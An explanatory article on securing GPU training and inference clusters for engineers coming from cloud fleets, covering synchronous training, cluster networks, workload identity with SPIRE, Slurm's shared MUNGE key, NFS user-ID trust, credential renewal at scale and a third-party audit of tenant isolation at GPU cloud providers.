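# Applying cloud and infrastructure security experience to GPU training and inference clusters

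## How a GPU cluster differs from a cloud fleet

A GPU cluster is a set of servers that have graphics processing units (GPUs) or other AI accelerators and are connected by networks fast enough for many of them to work on one job. AI developers use clusters to train models, which can take months, and then to run the finished models for users. A cloud fleet is the large pool of mostly independent, general-purpose servers behind a cloud platform or a big company's internal systems. Both use Linux, Ethernet and containers, and often the same scheduling software, so security engineers who move from fleets to clusters can reuse much of what they know. But many of their habits rely on the usually unstated assumption that any single server can disappear without users noticing, which is false in a training cluster.

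### A request and a training step

A request for a user's data shows how a cloud fleet makes its servers interchangeable. In Google Cloud's May 2024 description of its internal design, BeyondProd, the request first reaches a proxy at the edge of the network, which ends the encrypted connection from the internet and passes the request to the right application. The application confirms the user's identity with a central service, which returns a short-lived signed ticket. The application then sends the ticket with its request to a storage service. The storage service releases the data only if the application has a valid certificate and is allowed to make this kind of request, the ticket is genuine, and the user named on it is allowed to see the data.

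Google binds identities to services rather than to server names, so a new copy of a service can start on another machine under the same identity. This makes patching easier. Google applies critical security updates with no downtime by using a load balancer to move traffic gradually from the old copies to the new ones. Under the defaults described in AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*, Amazon's cloud immediately replaces a server that has stopped running, and replaces other unhealthy servers up to 10 percent of the group at a time. An engineer who suspects that an intruder has taken over a server can isolate it and let the fleet start a replacement.

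In training, by contrast, software spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of accelerators, each with its own worker process, because a large model and the optimizer data kept with it do not fit in one accelerator's memory. In each step, the workers run a batch of training text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and work backwards to find how each weight, one of the numbers that make up the model, should change. These proposed changes are called gradients. The workers then combine their gradients over the network in an operation called AllReduce, which leaves each worker with the same result. They update the weights and begin the next step.

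No worker can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so engineers call the method synchronous training. As a result, Wang (2026) notes in *SCOUT*, a paper on locating faulty machines in training jobs, a step runs no faster than its slowest required worker and stops if any required worker stops.

Large GPU clusters are interrupted often. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a working cluster of 504 GPUs. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Microsoft report of a failure every 45 minutes. Stragglers, meaning workers that lag behind the rest, also waste computing time. Wang cites a five-month trace in which they affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of the GPU-hours. Lablup adds that the main causes in that trace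 were uneven workloads, including garbage-collection pauses, rather than faulty hardware. A heavy-handed security agent could cause similar pauses.

Operators save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and optimizer data) at intervals, keep spare servers ready, and restart the whole job from the last good copy after a failure. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that up to 97 percent of training time was productive on a ByteDance cluster of 9,600 GPUs. Engineers there also deployed new versions of the training code partway through with negligible loss. Operators can therefore replace servers and change software in a training cluster, but they can't work through the servers a few at a time while the job keeps running.

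If a malware scan freezes one server in a cloud fleet for a minute, the fleet loses one server-minute, and the load balancer probably keeps users from noticing. The same freeze in Lablup's cluster would stall all 480 training GPUs and waste eight GPU-hours. On 16,384 GPUs, it would waste about 273 GPU-hours. The security team may also struggle to tell that its own tool caused the stall, because a healthy worker can be the first to report a timeout. In one production system that Wang cites, finding the faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

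Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, resembles a cloud fleet more than training does. An operator runs several copies of the model behind a gateway. The copies do not wait for one another, and if one stops, the others can take its traffic. Rolling updates work much as they do for any web service. But a large model spans several GPUs, so losing one GPU can take down the whole copy. Each copy also holds the full weights in memory on a system that takes input from customers or the public, whereas a training job has no outside users.

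### The parts of a cluster

Each server in Lablup's cluster has eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of its own fast memory. That memory holds the weights, gradients and intermediate results during training. In larger designs, the rack replaces the server as the natural unit. The rack in NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* has 18 trays of four GPUs, and all 72 GPUs share one domain of NVLink, NVIDIA's link for direct traffic between accelerators. Removing a bad tray therefore requires reconfiguring a link that the other 17 trays are using. The hardware owner maintains the accelerators, while the tenant (the customer or team using the cluster) decides what runs on them.

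The host CPUs in a GPU cluster do relatively little. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, write that they mostly run the processes that control the GPUs, set up network and storage calls, and may run a hypervisor. They still matter to a defender because they run the operating system and the logging and security agents that depend on it. On bare metal, where a tenant gets a whole physical server with no hypervisor, the tenant usually has root access and administers the operating system.

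Several networks connect the parts of a GPU cluster, and vendors count and name them differently. The division below is the most useful one for security.

The **front-end network** is ordinary Ethernet that links servers to users, the scheduler, storage services and the internet. A cloud engineer will recognise nearly everything on it. NVIDIA calls it the Tenant Access Network, and others call it the north-south network. The provider runs the switches, and the tenant normally writes its own firewall rules.

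The **interconnect** carries traffic between accelerators, using NVLink within a server or rack and InfiniBand or RoCE (which provides similar behaviour over Ethernet) between servers or racks. Each server in Lablup's cluster has 3.2 terabits per second of InfiniBand, compared with the 200 to 400 gigabits per second that Patel and Nishball give for a typical front-end connection in 2024. InfiniBand and RoCE use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. Oracle, which rents out bare-metal clusters, describes the network as part of the compute path. An inspection device that adds delay to this network slows the calculation. The provider administers the interconnect, but a tenant with root can still use the network cards in its own servers.

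The **storage network** carries training data in and checkpoints out. Lablup's cluster has a dedicated storage network, physically separate from the interconnect, while NVIDIA's reference design sends storage traffic over the front-end network. A newcomer should find out early which arrangement a site has, because on a shared front-end network a rule meant for internet traffic can also throttle checkpoints. The provider or a storage vendor usually runs the storage system, and the tenant decides who may read which files.

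The **management network** connects to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small separate computer inside a server that lets an administrator power it, monitor it and reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the server is down, so losing control of one is dangerous. NVIDIA (2026) requires companies that supply it with GPU capacity to put BMCs on a restricted network that administrators can enter only through a hardened gateway server. Only the provider has access to this network, and NVIDIA's software for managing bare-metal servers blocks a tenant even from the BMC of the machine it is renting.

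The scheduler decides which job runs on which servers. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, runs batch jobs that users submit to a queue, while Kubernetes, which comes from the cloud, keeps containers running. Many clusters use one of these, but some, such as Lablup's, have their own. A tenant may run its own scheduler. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* includes management servers that the tenant controls, so that the tenant can choose one. A provider may also offer Kubernetes as a managed service and run the control plane itself. In either case, anyone allowed to submit a job can run code on expensive machines that may be holding a model.

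### What there is to protect

The weights are the obvious target because they are the product of the whole training run, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security (2026)*, written for defence against the most capable attackers, places every system with direct access to protected weights in an isolated enclave, inside a network with no outside connection. The work it lists as needing such access includes training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internals, which together make up a large part of an AI developer's daily work. Cloud engineers usually think of their most valuable secret as something like a signing key, which never leaves its hardware module, whereas weights must constantly leave storage to be of any use.

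An attacker could also alter weights instead of copying them. Wang describes an accidental version of this, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Once AllReduce has mixed that number into the shared result, the result no longer shows which machine the number came from, and later checkpoints may preserve the damage. A compromised worker could in principle do the same deliberately, although making a change that serves an attacker's goal is much harder than causing random corruption.

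Training code and methods are smaller and easier to steal. A few files, or a researcher's memory of which experiments failed, can save a rival months. The training data may be licensed, personal or simply expensive to assemble. Inference clusters handle user prompts, which can contain anything from company source code to medical questions, and the operator's system instructions to the model. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* (GKE is its managed Kubernetes service) puts the weights and training pipeline in a "model" layer and the prompts in an "application" layer, partly because different people tend to be responsible for them.

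The compute itself is also a target. Patel and Nishball priced a standard eight-GPU server at about $270,000 in 2024, so the 128 servers in a modest 1,024-GPU cluster would cost roughly $35 million before networking. An intruder may want to steal time on the cluster or only to stop it, and in a synchronous job, halting one server can halt all of them.

### Three ways to get a cluster

An AI developer can rent a cluster from a hyperscale cloud such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, rent one from a specialised GPU cloud provider, or build its own. Patel and Nishball named CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius as the largest specialised providers, which are often called neoclouds. They listed Meta and Tesla among the companies that ran large fleets without renting them out. Which layers the security team can access depends on this choice. The table compares two common forms of rental.

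| Layer | Managed Kubernetes on a hyperscale cloud | Bare metal from a GPU cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power, hardware repair | Provider | Provider |
| BMCs and firmware | Provider | Provider |
| Network equipment and separation of tenants | Provider | Provider |
| Server operating system | Provider runs the host; customer configures the security of its own nodes | Tenant |
| Scheduler | Provider runs the control plane; customer sets access rules | Tenant, unless it buys a managed service |
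| Weights, code, data, user accounts | Customer | Tenant |

Responsibility for the operating system varies by product. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which assumes managed Kubernetes, gives the operator control of everything from the host operating system down. With NVIDIA's bare-metal software, the user must patch and configure the operating system. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes CoreWeave responsible for the platform, compute, network and physical layers, but leaves any guest operating system on a virtual server to the client. An engineer used to the provider patching the host may find that nobody has been patching the hosts in a bare-metal cluster. Cisco (2026) warns that customers of such clouds inherit a much larger security footprint. Cisco sells security products, but its warning is consistent with the division of duties that the providers publish.

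Providers that promise to keep tenants apart may also do so in quite different ways. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, and a provider can use it to enforce network rules where a tenant with root cannot reach them. According to CoreWeave's *The Bar CISOs Should Set for AI Infrastructure*, the company runs its networking, storage and security functions on DPUs. Patel and Nishball advised people starting a GPU cloud to leave out DPUs to save money.

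In its own data centre, a developer owns every layer, as Rapid7 notes of on-premises systems generally, including firmware and BMCs, which many cloud engineers have never had to think about. Some AI developers are now taking over layers that they used to leave to a cloud provider. Several organisations can still be involved in running a cluster that one developer owns. Five organisations, including the storage vendor and NVIDIA's Korean office, shared the monitoring of Lablup's cluster. They needed one another's measurements to diagnose a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 servers but had not shown up in tests on two to four. To investigate an intrusion that crossed the same boundaries, the parties would presumably need to pool their evidence in the same way, which would go better if they had agreed on it beforehand.

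### Purpose, mechanism and cost

A security skill transfers from a cloud fleet to a GPU cluster if the purpose, mechanism and cost of the control involved all stay the same. The purpose is the harm the control prevents, and the mechanism is how it technically works. In a cluster, the cost has to include idle accelerators as well as licences and staff time. If the control no longer has a purpose, the engineer can drop it. If the mechanism is no longer available, the engineer needs another way to prevent the same harm. A control whose cost alone has changed may still be worth using at a different time or in a different place.

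To patch a physical host, Google Cloud moves ordinary virtual machines to another host while they run, so the customer's work continues. GPU hosts also need patching, but Google Cloud cannot migrate a running virtual machine that has GPUs attached, so it stops the machine for maintenance, typically about once every two weeks. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* gives the warning time as 60 minutes for most GPUs and 10 minutes for three machine types, the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra. Stopping one machine stops the synchronous job it belongs to, and the job loses all its work since the last checkpoint unless the training software watches for the warning and saves a new checkpoint in time.

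## Identity for jobs, services and machines

A training job can run for weeks after the researcher who submitted it has logged off, and it has to read data and save checkpoints the whole time. It therefore needs its own credential, called a workload identity. A researcher's login proves who the researcher is, while a machine's identity proves which server a connection reaches, and attestation (signed evidence from the hardware) can add which firmware and software that server started with. Neither is enough to decide who may read a model's weights, because one researcher may run several jobs with different needs, and one server runs many people's jobs over its life.

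### How a cloud service gets its credentials

The old way to let a service reach storage was to copy a long-lived key into its configuration, where anyone who found the key could use it until somebody changed it. Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials instead in every production cluster. In Kubernetes, a pod is a group of one or more containers that start together, and it runs under a name called a service account. In Amazon's managed Kubernetes system, an administrator links the service account to a role, which is a set of permissions (AWS, 2025). Each new pod receives a file containing a token, which lasts 24 hours in the example in AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*. An agent on the same server fetches temporary credentials for the role from Amazon, and the software in the pod collects them from the agent, so nobody has to write a secret into the code.

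SPIRE does much the same on any mix of clouds and physical servers. It is open-source software that implements SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that an agent on each server must first prove to a central service which server it is on. In Amazon's cloud, the agent sends an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the central service checks it with Amazon. A physical server may have no such document, so the agent can use a key in the server's trusted platform module (a security chip) or a one-time token. SPIFFE calls this step node attestation, although a cloud identity document doesn't show what firmware the machine is running.

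The central service then sends the agent a list of the workloads that may run on that server, and the agent obtains their certificates in advance. When a process requests a certificate, the agent identifies the process through the operating system. It then looks up properties such as the process's user account or Kubernetes service account and returns the certificate that matches them.

### From one submission to 16,384 processes

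A training job on Kubernetes can get its credentials in the same way, with some limitations. Amazon's system allows up to 5,000 links between roles and service accounts in each cluster, and a new link can take several seconds to take effect. A team that wants a separate identity for each job should create the link before the job starts. Some training jobs use the server's network connection directly for speed. AWS warns that pods set up this way can always reach the server's metadata service. They may be able to use it to get credentials for the server's role, and perhaps those of other pods, so the server's role should have as few permissions as possible.

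On Slurm, a researcher logs in to a submission server and runs a command that sends the job to the controller. The command includes proof of the researcher's user number, the integer that Linux uses to identify an account. The controller checks the proof and queues the job. Once enough servers are free, the Slurm daemon on each one starts the processes under that user number. A job on 2,048 servers with eight accelerators each has 16,384 processes, which all need storage at about the same moment.

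A job may need only its user number to read training data on a shared file system, but that number is useless for data in cloud object storage. The easy fix is to leave a long-lived cloud key in the researcher's home directory, where every job that the researcher runs can read it. SPIRE now offers a better fix through a built-in plug-in, listed in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, that recognises processes by their Slurm job information. An administrator can use it to reserve a certificate for certain jobs, and can set up the cloud provider to exchange that certificate for storage access.

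All 16,384 processes still have the same permissions, because they need much the same data. An attacker who breaks into one server can reach everything the job can, so a job should be able to read its own dataset and write its own checkpoints but not read another team's weights.

### The scheduler's shared key

Slurm was developed in supercomputing centres, where one group of administrators usually controlled every machine and most users were colleagues. It commonly authenticates its messages with MUNGE, a small service that runs on each server. When a user runs a Slurm command, the local MUNGE service uses a key to encrypt a short message containing the user's numeric ID, adds a code that reveals tampering, and sets an expiry time. The MUNGE service on the receiving server checks the message with the same key. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops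 Slurm, tells administrators to install an identical key on every server.

MUNGE uses the same key to create and check messages, so any server that can check a message can also forge one. An intruder with root on a single GPU server can read the key and pose as any user on the cluster. In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a buffer overflow that let an ordinary local user extract key material from the service's memory (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). The attacker could then impersonate users including root, according to the US government's record of the flaw (NVD, *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*). Version 0.5.18 fixes the flaw, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that had used it. Installing the patch doesn't invalidate a key that someone has already copied, so Dunlap also advised sites to schedule time to generate new keys.

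Slurm has had its own replacement for MUNGE since version 23.11, but SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* shows that it also needs one key shared by all hosts. That key is easier to rotate, because since version 24.05 the key file can hold several keys with expiry dates, so an administrator can change keys without restarting the whole cluster at once. Slurm can also accept web-style signed tokens from client commands, which might let an operator keep the shared key off some login nodes.

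SchedMD's *TLS* describes an option that lets Slurm's components encrypt their connections and identify themselves with certificates from a common authority. SchedMD's *TLS Certificate Manager* describes how each GPU server can obtain its own renewable certificate after the controller checks a token unique to that server. A separate setting controls how Slurm identifies users, so turning on TLS does not by itself remove the shared key.

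The certificate manager is also new, having arrived in version 25.05. Garey's notes for the next release, *Slurm versions 25.05.1 and 24.11.6 are now available*, list fixes for "many issues" with it. In a September 2025 post to Slurm's mailing list, *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together?*, a user reported errors from a cluster with TLS turned on. PMIx is the software that a job's processes use to find one another when they start. A site should probably try TLS with a real multi-server job before enabling it everywhere.

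### User numbers in file requests

Many shared file systems use NFS, a protocol for reading files over a network. Under its common AUTH_SYS method, as Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* explains, the client machine sends the user's ID number and group numbers, and the storage server uses them to determine which files the user may open. A cloud engineer can compare this to a web service that lets the browser fill in the name of the logged-in user. Anyone with root access on one GPU server can send a colleague's number and read the colleague's files. Many NFS servers ignore claims to be root, but an intruder can still claim to be another user. USENIX's *musings*, a security column, describes a tool that already exploited this weakness in 1991 by letting its user put any number into a request.

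Noveck (2026) writes in an IETF draft, *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, that the earlier treatment of AUTH_SYS was a mistake. Previous specifications listed it as optional without warning of the danger, and people kept using it heavily. The draft would advise against using it unprotected, but the working group is reluctant to ban it because so many existing systems depend on it.

One remedy is Kerberos, in which a central service gives each user a ticket that the storage server can check. An intruder on a compute server can then misuse only the tickets of people working on it. Tickets expire, so a long job has to keep renewing them. Another remedy is NFS over TLS, which is simpler for a batch job but verifies only the connecting machine, so an intruder on a machine with a valid certificate can still send any user number. If a site uses TLS alone, the storage administrator should also limit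 which directories each compute server can mount.

### Root SSH keys

Some older tools start a job by opening an SSH connection (a remote login) to every server involved. To avoid passwords, administrators often give all the servers the same root key, so an intruder who gets root on one has root on the rest.

Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) audited GPU cloud providers for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. One provider confirmed that it had set up shared root SSH across a cluster's servers, and that its own infrastructure key gave passwordless access to all of them. Anyone who stole that key would have controlled the whole cluster, however carefully the tenant had managed its own accounts. The provider had handed the cluster over before finishing its production setup, so its finished clusters may be better protected. Even so, a tenant renting bare metal should ask which provider keys the servers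 accept, and check the answer on the servers.

Slurm can start processes through its own daemons, so most jobs don't need root SSH between servers. Administrators still need access, for which they can use SSH certificates that name one person and expire within hours, with approval for the more sensitive servers. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI developers generally allow a provider's operators only read access to their systems.

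### Renewing credentials during a run

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do, but a long job has to renew them many times. Suppose 2,048 servers run eight processes each for 54 days, and every process renews its storage credential once an hour. The job would need 2,048 × 8 × 54 × 24, or about 21.2 million, renewals. If one in a million fails in a way that kills the process, the job would stop about 21 times. If each server instead renewed once an hour for all its processes, there would be about 2.65 million renewals and fewer than three stops. The failure rate is an assumption chosen to show the effect of scale.

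Amazon's agent already fetches credentials once per server rather than once per pod. In a cloud fleet, the failure of a shared agent can take down eight services instead of one. A synchronous job stops when it loses any process, so losing eight is no worse than losing one.

Meta's Llama 3 training run was about the size of this example, and 21 more stops would have added 5 percent to the unexpected interruptions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. Large jobs have since become more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, the job in the example would have about 254 interruptions, and another 21 would add 8 percent.

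A small trial could easily miss the problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 GPUs. If every process renewed hourly, a job of that size would make about 620,000 renewals in 54 days. At one fatal failure per million renewals, the job would probably finish without a stop.

The best protection is to renew early, so that there is time to retry if an attempt fails. SPIRE normally renews a certificate halfway through its life. An older version of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default lifetime of one hour, which leaves 30 minutes to retry. Renewing this early doubles the number of renewals, but the extra time is worth it. AWS advises refreshing temporary credentials five minutes before they expire, which may be plenty for a web service but leaves a training job little time if there is an outage.

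Retries help when failures are independent. If one attempt in a hundred fails, three in a row will fail only once in a million. During an outage of the identity service, every attempt fails, and the outcome depends on how long the process can keep running. Retries can also overload the service. Because a training job's processes start together, their credentials tend to expire together, and 16,384 requests may arrive within a second or two. Spread over an hour, the same requests would average fewer than five a second. SPIRE's agent therefore waits longer after each failure and randomly varies the wait by 10 percent. By default the wait can grow to four minutes, which SPIFFE acknowledges is too long for some sites, but an administrator can shorten it.

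To survive longer outages, a site has to accept longer-lived credentials. SPIRE has a setting for this, with a minimum target of 24 hours, but it takes effect only if certificates last at least 12 hours longer than the target. A full day's protection therefore requires 36-hour certificates, and a thief could use a stolen one for up to 36 hours. That may be acceptable for a job that can only read one dataset, but not for an administrator's credential. One AWS software library instead extends the expiry time of existing credentials when the credential service is unavailable and tries again later. This works only if the storage service still accepts them.

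Training software should also pause and retry when storage refuses a request, since a process with data already in memory can often keep running for a while. Switching off the identity service for ten minutes during a test job is the simplest way to check that all this works.

### How directly the skill transfers

AI developers want engineers with identity skills. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, asks for someone to build credential issuance, rotation and workload authentication, and lists experience with SPIFFE and SPIRE as an advantage. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* describes a team that designs authentication for the training infrastructure and calls the work "largely greenfield", so a new hire may have to design a system as well as run one. The advertisements also ask for network segmentation and encryption, and they don't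 rank these skills by how easily they transfer, so they don't show that identity is the skill cloud engineers can reuse most directly.

Identity work has the same purpose in a GPU cluster as in a cloud fleet, which is to give each job only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. The mechanism is nearly the same on managed Kubernetes but quite different on Slurm with NFS, where SPIRE's Slurm plug-in can give jobs cloud credentials without changing how Slurm or the file system identifies users. The consequences of failure also differ when training is synchronous, because one failed credential renewal can stop the whole job.

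The claim holds well for inference and fairly well for training on Kubernetes. Even there, experience with firewall rules on the front-end network may transfer just as directly, because the equipment and the consequences of a mistake are more familiar. The claim is weaker on a bare-metal Slurm cluster, where a new engineer would probably do more good in the first month by finding out who holds the MUNGE key and the root SSH keys than by deploying SPIRE.

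## Separating tenants on networks, control planes and shared machines

An intruder who has stolen a scheduler key or a root SSH key still has to reach a server that accepts it. Segmentation uses network rules to control which machines and services can connect to one another. Workload isolation limits what a process can reach on its own machine, such as another tenant's files, memory or GPU. In a public cloud, the provider's hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server) handles much of both, so a cloud engineer may never have had to think about them separately.

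Two tenants may have containers on the same GPU server while the network blocks all traffic between them. If one tenant breaks out of its container and becomes root on the server, it can read the other's files and memory without sending a packet, so the firewall can't stop it. If each tenant instead has its own server but the network between them is open, each can connect directly to any unprotected service on the other's server without a break-out. After a break-out on a shared server, network segmentation still limits how many other machines the intruder can attack, but it can't protect the shared server itself.

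### Controls that carry over

Public clouds give each customer a virtual network, and the front-end network of a GPU cluster can work the same way. VXLAN, a common method, wraps each packet in a second packet that carries a 24-bit network number, and the equipment delivers it only to machines on the network with that number. The older VLAN method uses a 12-bit number, which allows about 4,000 networks instead of 16 million. In a cloud, the hypervisor can add the number, where the customer can't change it. On bare metal, the provider has to add it on a switch or a DPU. A firewall on the server itself can protect the tenant, but the tenant has root and can turn it off, so other tenants can't rely on it.

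Default-deny rules, which block every connection that an administrator hasn't specifically allowed, also carry over. In Kubernetes, a pod accepts connections from any other pod until an administrator applies a network policy to it. Administrators usually apply one policy that covers every pod and allows nothing, then add others for the connections each service needs. Kubernetes only stores the policies, and a separate network plug-in has to enforce them. If the plug-in doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them without an error and the traffic keeps flowing. An engineer should therefore test a policy by trying a connection that it ought to block.

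A web service may need a handful of connections that rarely change, whereas all the workers in a training job need to reach one another until the job ends and its servers go to somebody else. Network rules for training therefore have to change as jobs start and end, letting each job's workers reach one another, the scheduler, storage and the identity service. Pod policies often don't apply to jobs that use the server's network connection directly, and they don't cover RDMA traffic on the interconnect, so the provider needs controls in the network equipment too.

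KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) warns that a default-deny rule for outbound traffic can break DNS, the service that turns machine names into addresses. In a training job, the mistake might not show until a worker restarts and has to look up the others, perhaps days into the run. A short trial job that includes a forced restart would reveal the problem.

Closing the management network serves the same purpose and works the same way as in any data centre. It takes no GPU time, because training jobs don't use that network. The provider should put switch logins and the management ports of DPUs behind the same barrier as the BMCs.

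A Kubernetes control plane consists mainly of a server that accepts commands, a database that records what should be running, and a scheduler that assigns pods to machines. An administrator can divide one cluster into namespaces and confine each tenant to one. But some records, including those for the machines, belong to the whole cluster, so tenants who need to manage them interfere with one another or see more than they should. Giving each tenant a separate control plane solves this and lets tenants upgrade Kubernetes at different times.

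Tenants with separate control planes can still share the servers that run their containers. To isolate tenants on those servers, a provider can run each tenant's containers inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel (the core of the operating system). An intruder who breaks out of a container then controls a virtual machine that holds only that tenant's work, and must also defeat the hypervisor to reach other tenants.

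### What SemiAnalysis found

The research firm SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds in a series called ClusterMAX. For the third edition, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth from April to July 2026, and ran lighter checks on many more providers that offered only single machines. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* lists 84 providers in the second edition, from November 2025.

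The team began by checking whether software was up to date and ended up doing full security audits for free. Its testing tool runs from the tenant's side. It detects whether it is on a Slurm cluster, a Kubernetes cluster, a virtual machine, bare metal or a container, and compares the installed software with the oldest versions without known serious flaws. The auditors also tested configurations and interviewed providers and their customers about what tenants can't see, such as how the provider manages firmware.

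The auditors looked only for flaws and mistakes that had already been publicly described, some of them more than three years earlier. To show providers that a flaw mattered, they built demonstrations, writing most of the code by hand or with open-weight AI models. One of those models sometimes produced false positives, so the auditors used another model to check the results against a set of criteria. They gave each provider 90 days to fix its problems. When a provider was slow or hostile, they took further steps, such as telling its customers and investors. By publication, every provider had either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a retest.

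The auditors found six ways for one tenant to see information about others:

- The provider had left its BMC network open to tenants.
- The front-end network had no separate virtual network for each tenant.
- The provider had set InfiniBand's security keys wrongly or not at all.
- Storage servers did not properly enforce who could use which volume.
- Tenants could get from their virtual network to the physical storage network beneath it.
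- A monitoring dashboard used a credential that could read every tenant's data.

They also broke out of containers to gain root and read other tenants' data through misconfigured Kubernetes services. In the worst case, they ran code in another tenant's environment. Across the audit, the exposed information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and one national intelligence agency.

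Nanos and colleagues blame bad designs more than individual mistakes. They call a design bad if a single error, such as a missed patch, immediately exposes one tenant to another. Slow patching makes such errors more likely. Only a few of the providers automatically tracked new security bulletins, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

Even highly rated providers had gaps. Microsoft's Azure met the minimum versions for two container components on Kubernetes, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in both the Slurm and Kubernetes environments. An unnamed provider with a much lower rating failed all four checks in one comparison. Its version of Docker, a common container system, had a flaw in the file-copying command that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Docker 29.5.1 fixes the flaw.

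### A shared control plane

The worst case involved vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane on a shared cluster. The provider had chosen its Shared Nodes mode, in which tenants' containers still run on the same servers. From inside their own tenancy, the auditors could see other tenants' namespace names, the server labels and the physical machines' resources. The provider also reassigned servers from one tenant to another without a fresh installation.

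They also found that all the cluster's software was at least two years out of date. This included the GPU operator, which installs and updates GPU drivers and related tools across a Kubernetes cluster, so neglecting it affected every server. The provider had not correctly enforced its default-deny policy. The kubelet, the agent that starts and manages containers on each server, was reachable from the public internet.

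Together, these mistakes gave the auditors three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its environment. They demonstrated one in an afternoon, using a second tenancy the provider had set up for them. One of the real tenants on the same infrastructure was a well-known company selling access to AI models. The provider fixed the problems over a few months, mainly by following vCluster's instructions and upgrading the software.

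vCluster, the company behind the software, replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). The reply confirms the findings but says the provider ignored vCluster's documentation, which tells anyone who needs strong separation to use Private Nodes, a mode that gives each tenant its own servers. Shared Nodes separates control planes and was meant for teams inside one company. Even with Private Nodes, the provider must put each tenant's servers on a separate virtual network.

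CoreWeave faced the same limits years earlier. Its first platform gave each tenant a namespace on a shared cluster and used vCluster to add separate control planes. According to vCluster, this helped tenants manage their own resources, but the only defences beyond the containers themselves were network policies and admission control (rules about which pods may run). CoreWeave eventually built its own Kubernetes service, which took a large team several years. Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025, so a new provider no longer has to do all that work itself, though vCluster has a commercial interest in this comparison.

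### Ordinary mistakes and GPU mistakes

An experienced cloud engineer would recognize most of the failures. The table sorts them by whether they depend on hardware or software specific to GPU clusters.

| Failure | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No virtual network for each tenant | Ordinary | Add one, and enforce it outside the tenant's control |
| Default-deny policy not in force | Ordinary | Use a plug-in that enforces it, and test a forbidden connection |
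| Server agents open to the internet | Ordinary | Move them to private addresses |
| Shared control plane and servers | Ordinary | Give each outside tenant its own of both |
| Weak storage permissions, or a route to the physical storage network | Ordinary | Check access on the storage server; close the route |
| One monitoring credential for all tenants | Ordinary | Limit each credential to one tenant's data |
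| Open BMC network | Ordinary in data centres, but new to many cloud engineers | Restrict it to administrators |
| Outdated container software | Ordinary | Update it |
| Outdated GPU driver or container toolkit | GPU-specific | Update it, and put a virtual machine around each tenant's containers |
| Wrong or missing InfiniBand keys | GPU-specific | Set the keys and remove tenants from the default partition |
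| DPU open to the tenant's server | GPU-specific | Use the mode that treats the server as untrusted |

Only one of the six ways of seeing other tenants' information, the faulty InfiniBand keys, depended on technology that a cloud engineer is unlikely to have used. An engineer who knew nothing about GPUs could have prevented much of what the auditors found, because some providers had skipped work that the rest of the industry regards as basic.

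The audit can't show how common each mistake is. The article reports some failures at "multiple" providers and others at just one, without giving a count for each kind. The providers with the most serious failures remain anonymous, so customers can't tell whether theirs was among them. The clusters may also not have been typical, since a provider expecting an auditor might tidy up first, or might hand over machines before they are ready, as the one with the shared root SSH key did.

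SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, because an alarming audit makes its ratings look more necessary. It sells research, and the article promotes both its testing tool and its next set of ratings. When it released the second edition of the ratings, SemiAnalysis noted that its highest-rated neoclouds had booked nearly $400 billion of future business since the first, and took this as a sign that the ratings reach buyers of computing. Providers care about the ratings too. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* advertises its place in the top tier. vCluster's reply supports the account of the worst case, but vCluster had little reason to dispute the facts because the reply blames the provider. The individual findings are still believable, because they involve known flaws and the providers agreed to fix them.

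### How a GPU weakens a container

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. It shares the host's kernel with every other container on that machine. A web service uses common kernel operations, such as opening a file or sending data, and a security team can block many that it doesn't need. A program that uses a GPU must also communicate with the GPU driver, part of which runs inside the kernel with full privileges.

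The program sends its requests through special device files, and the driver carries them out, for example by reserving GPU memory or starting a calculation. If the driver fails to check a request properly, a program in the container may be able to gain control of the host. The security team can't block the device files, because the program needs them to use the GPU.

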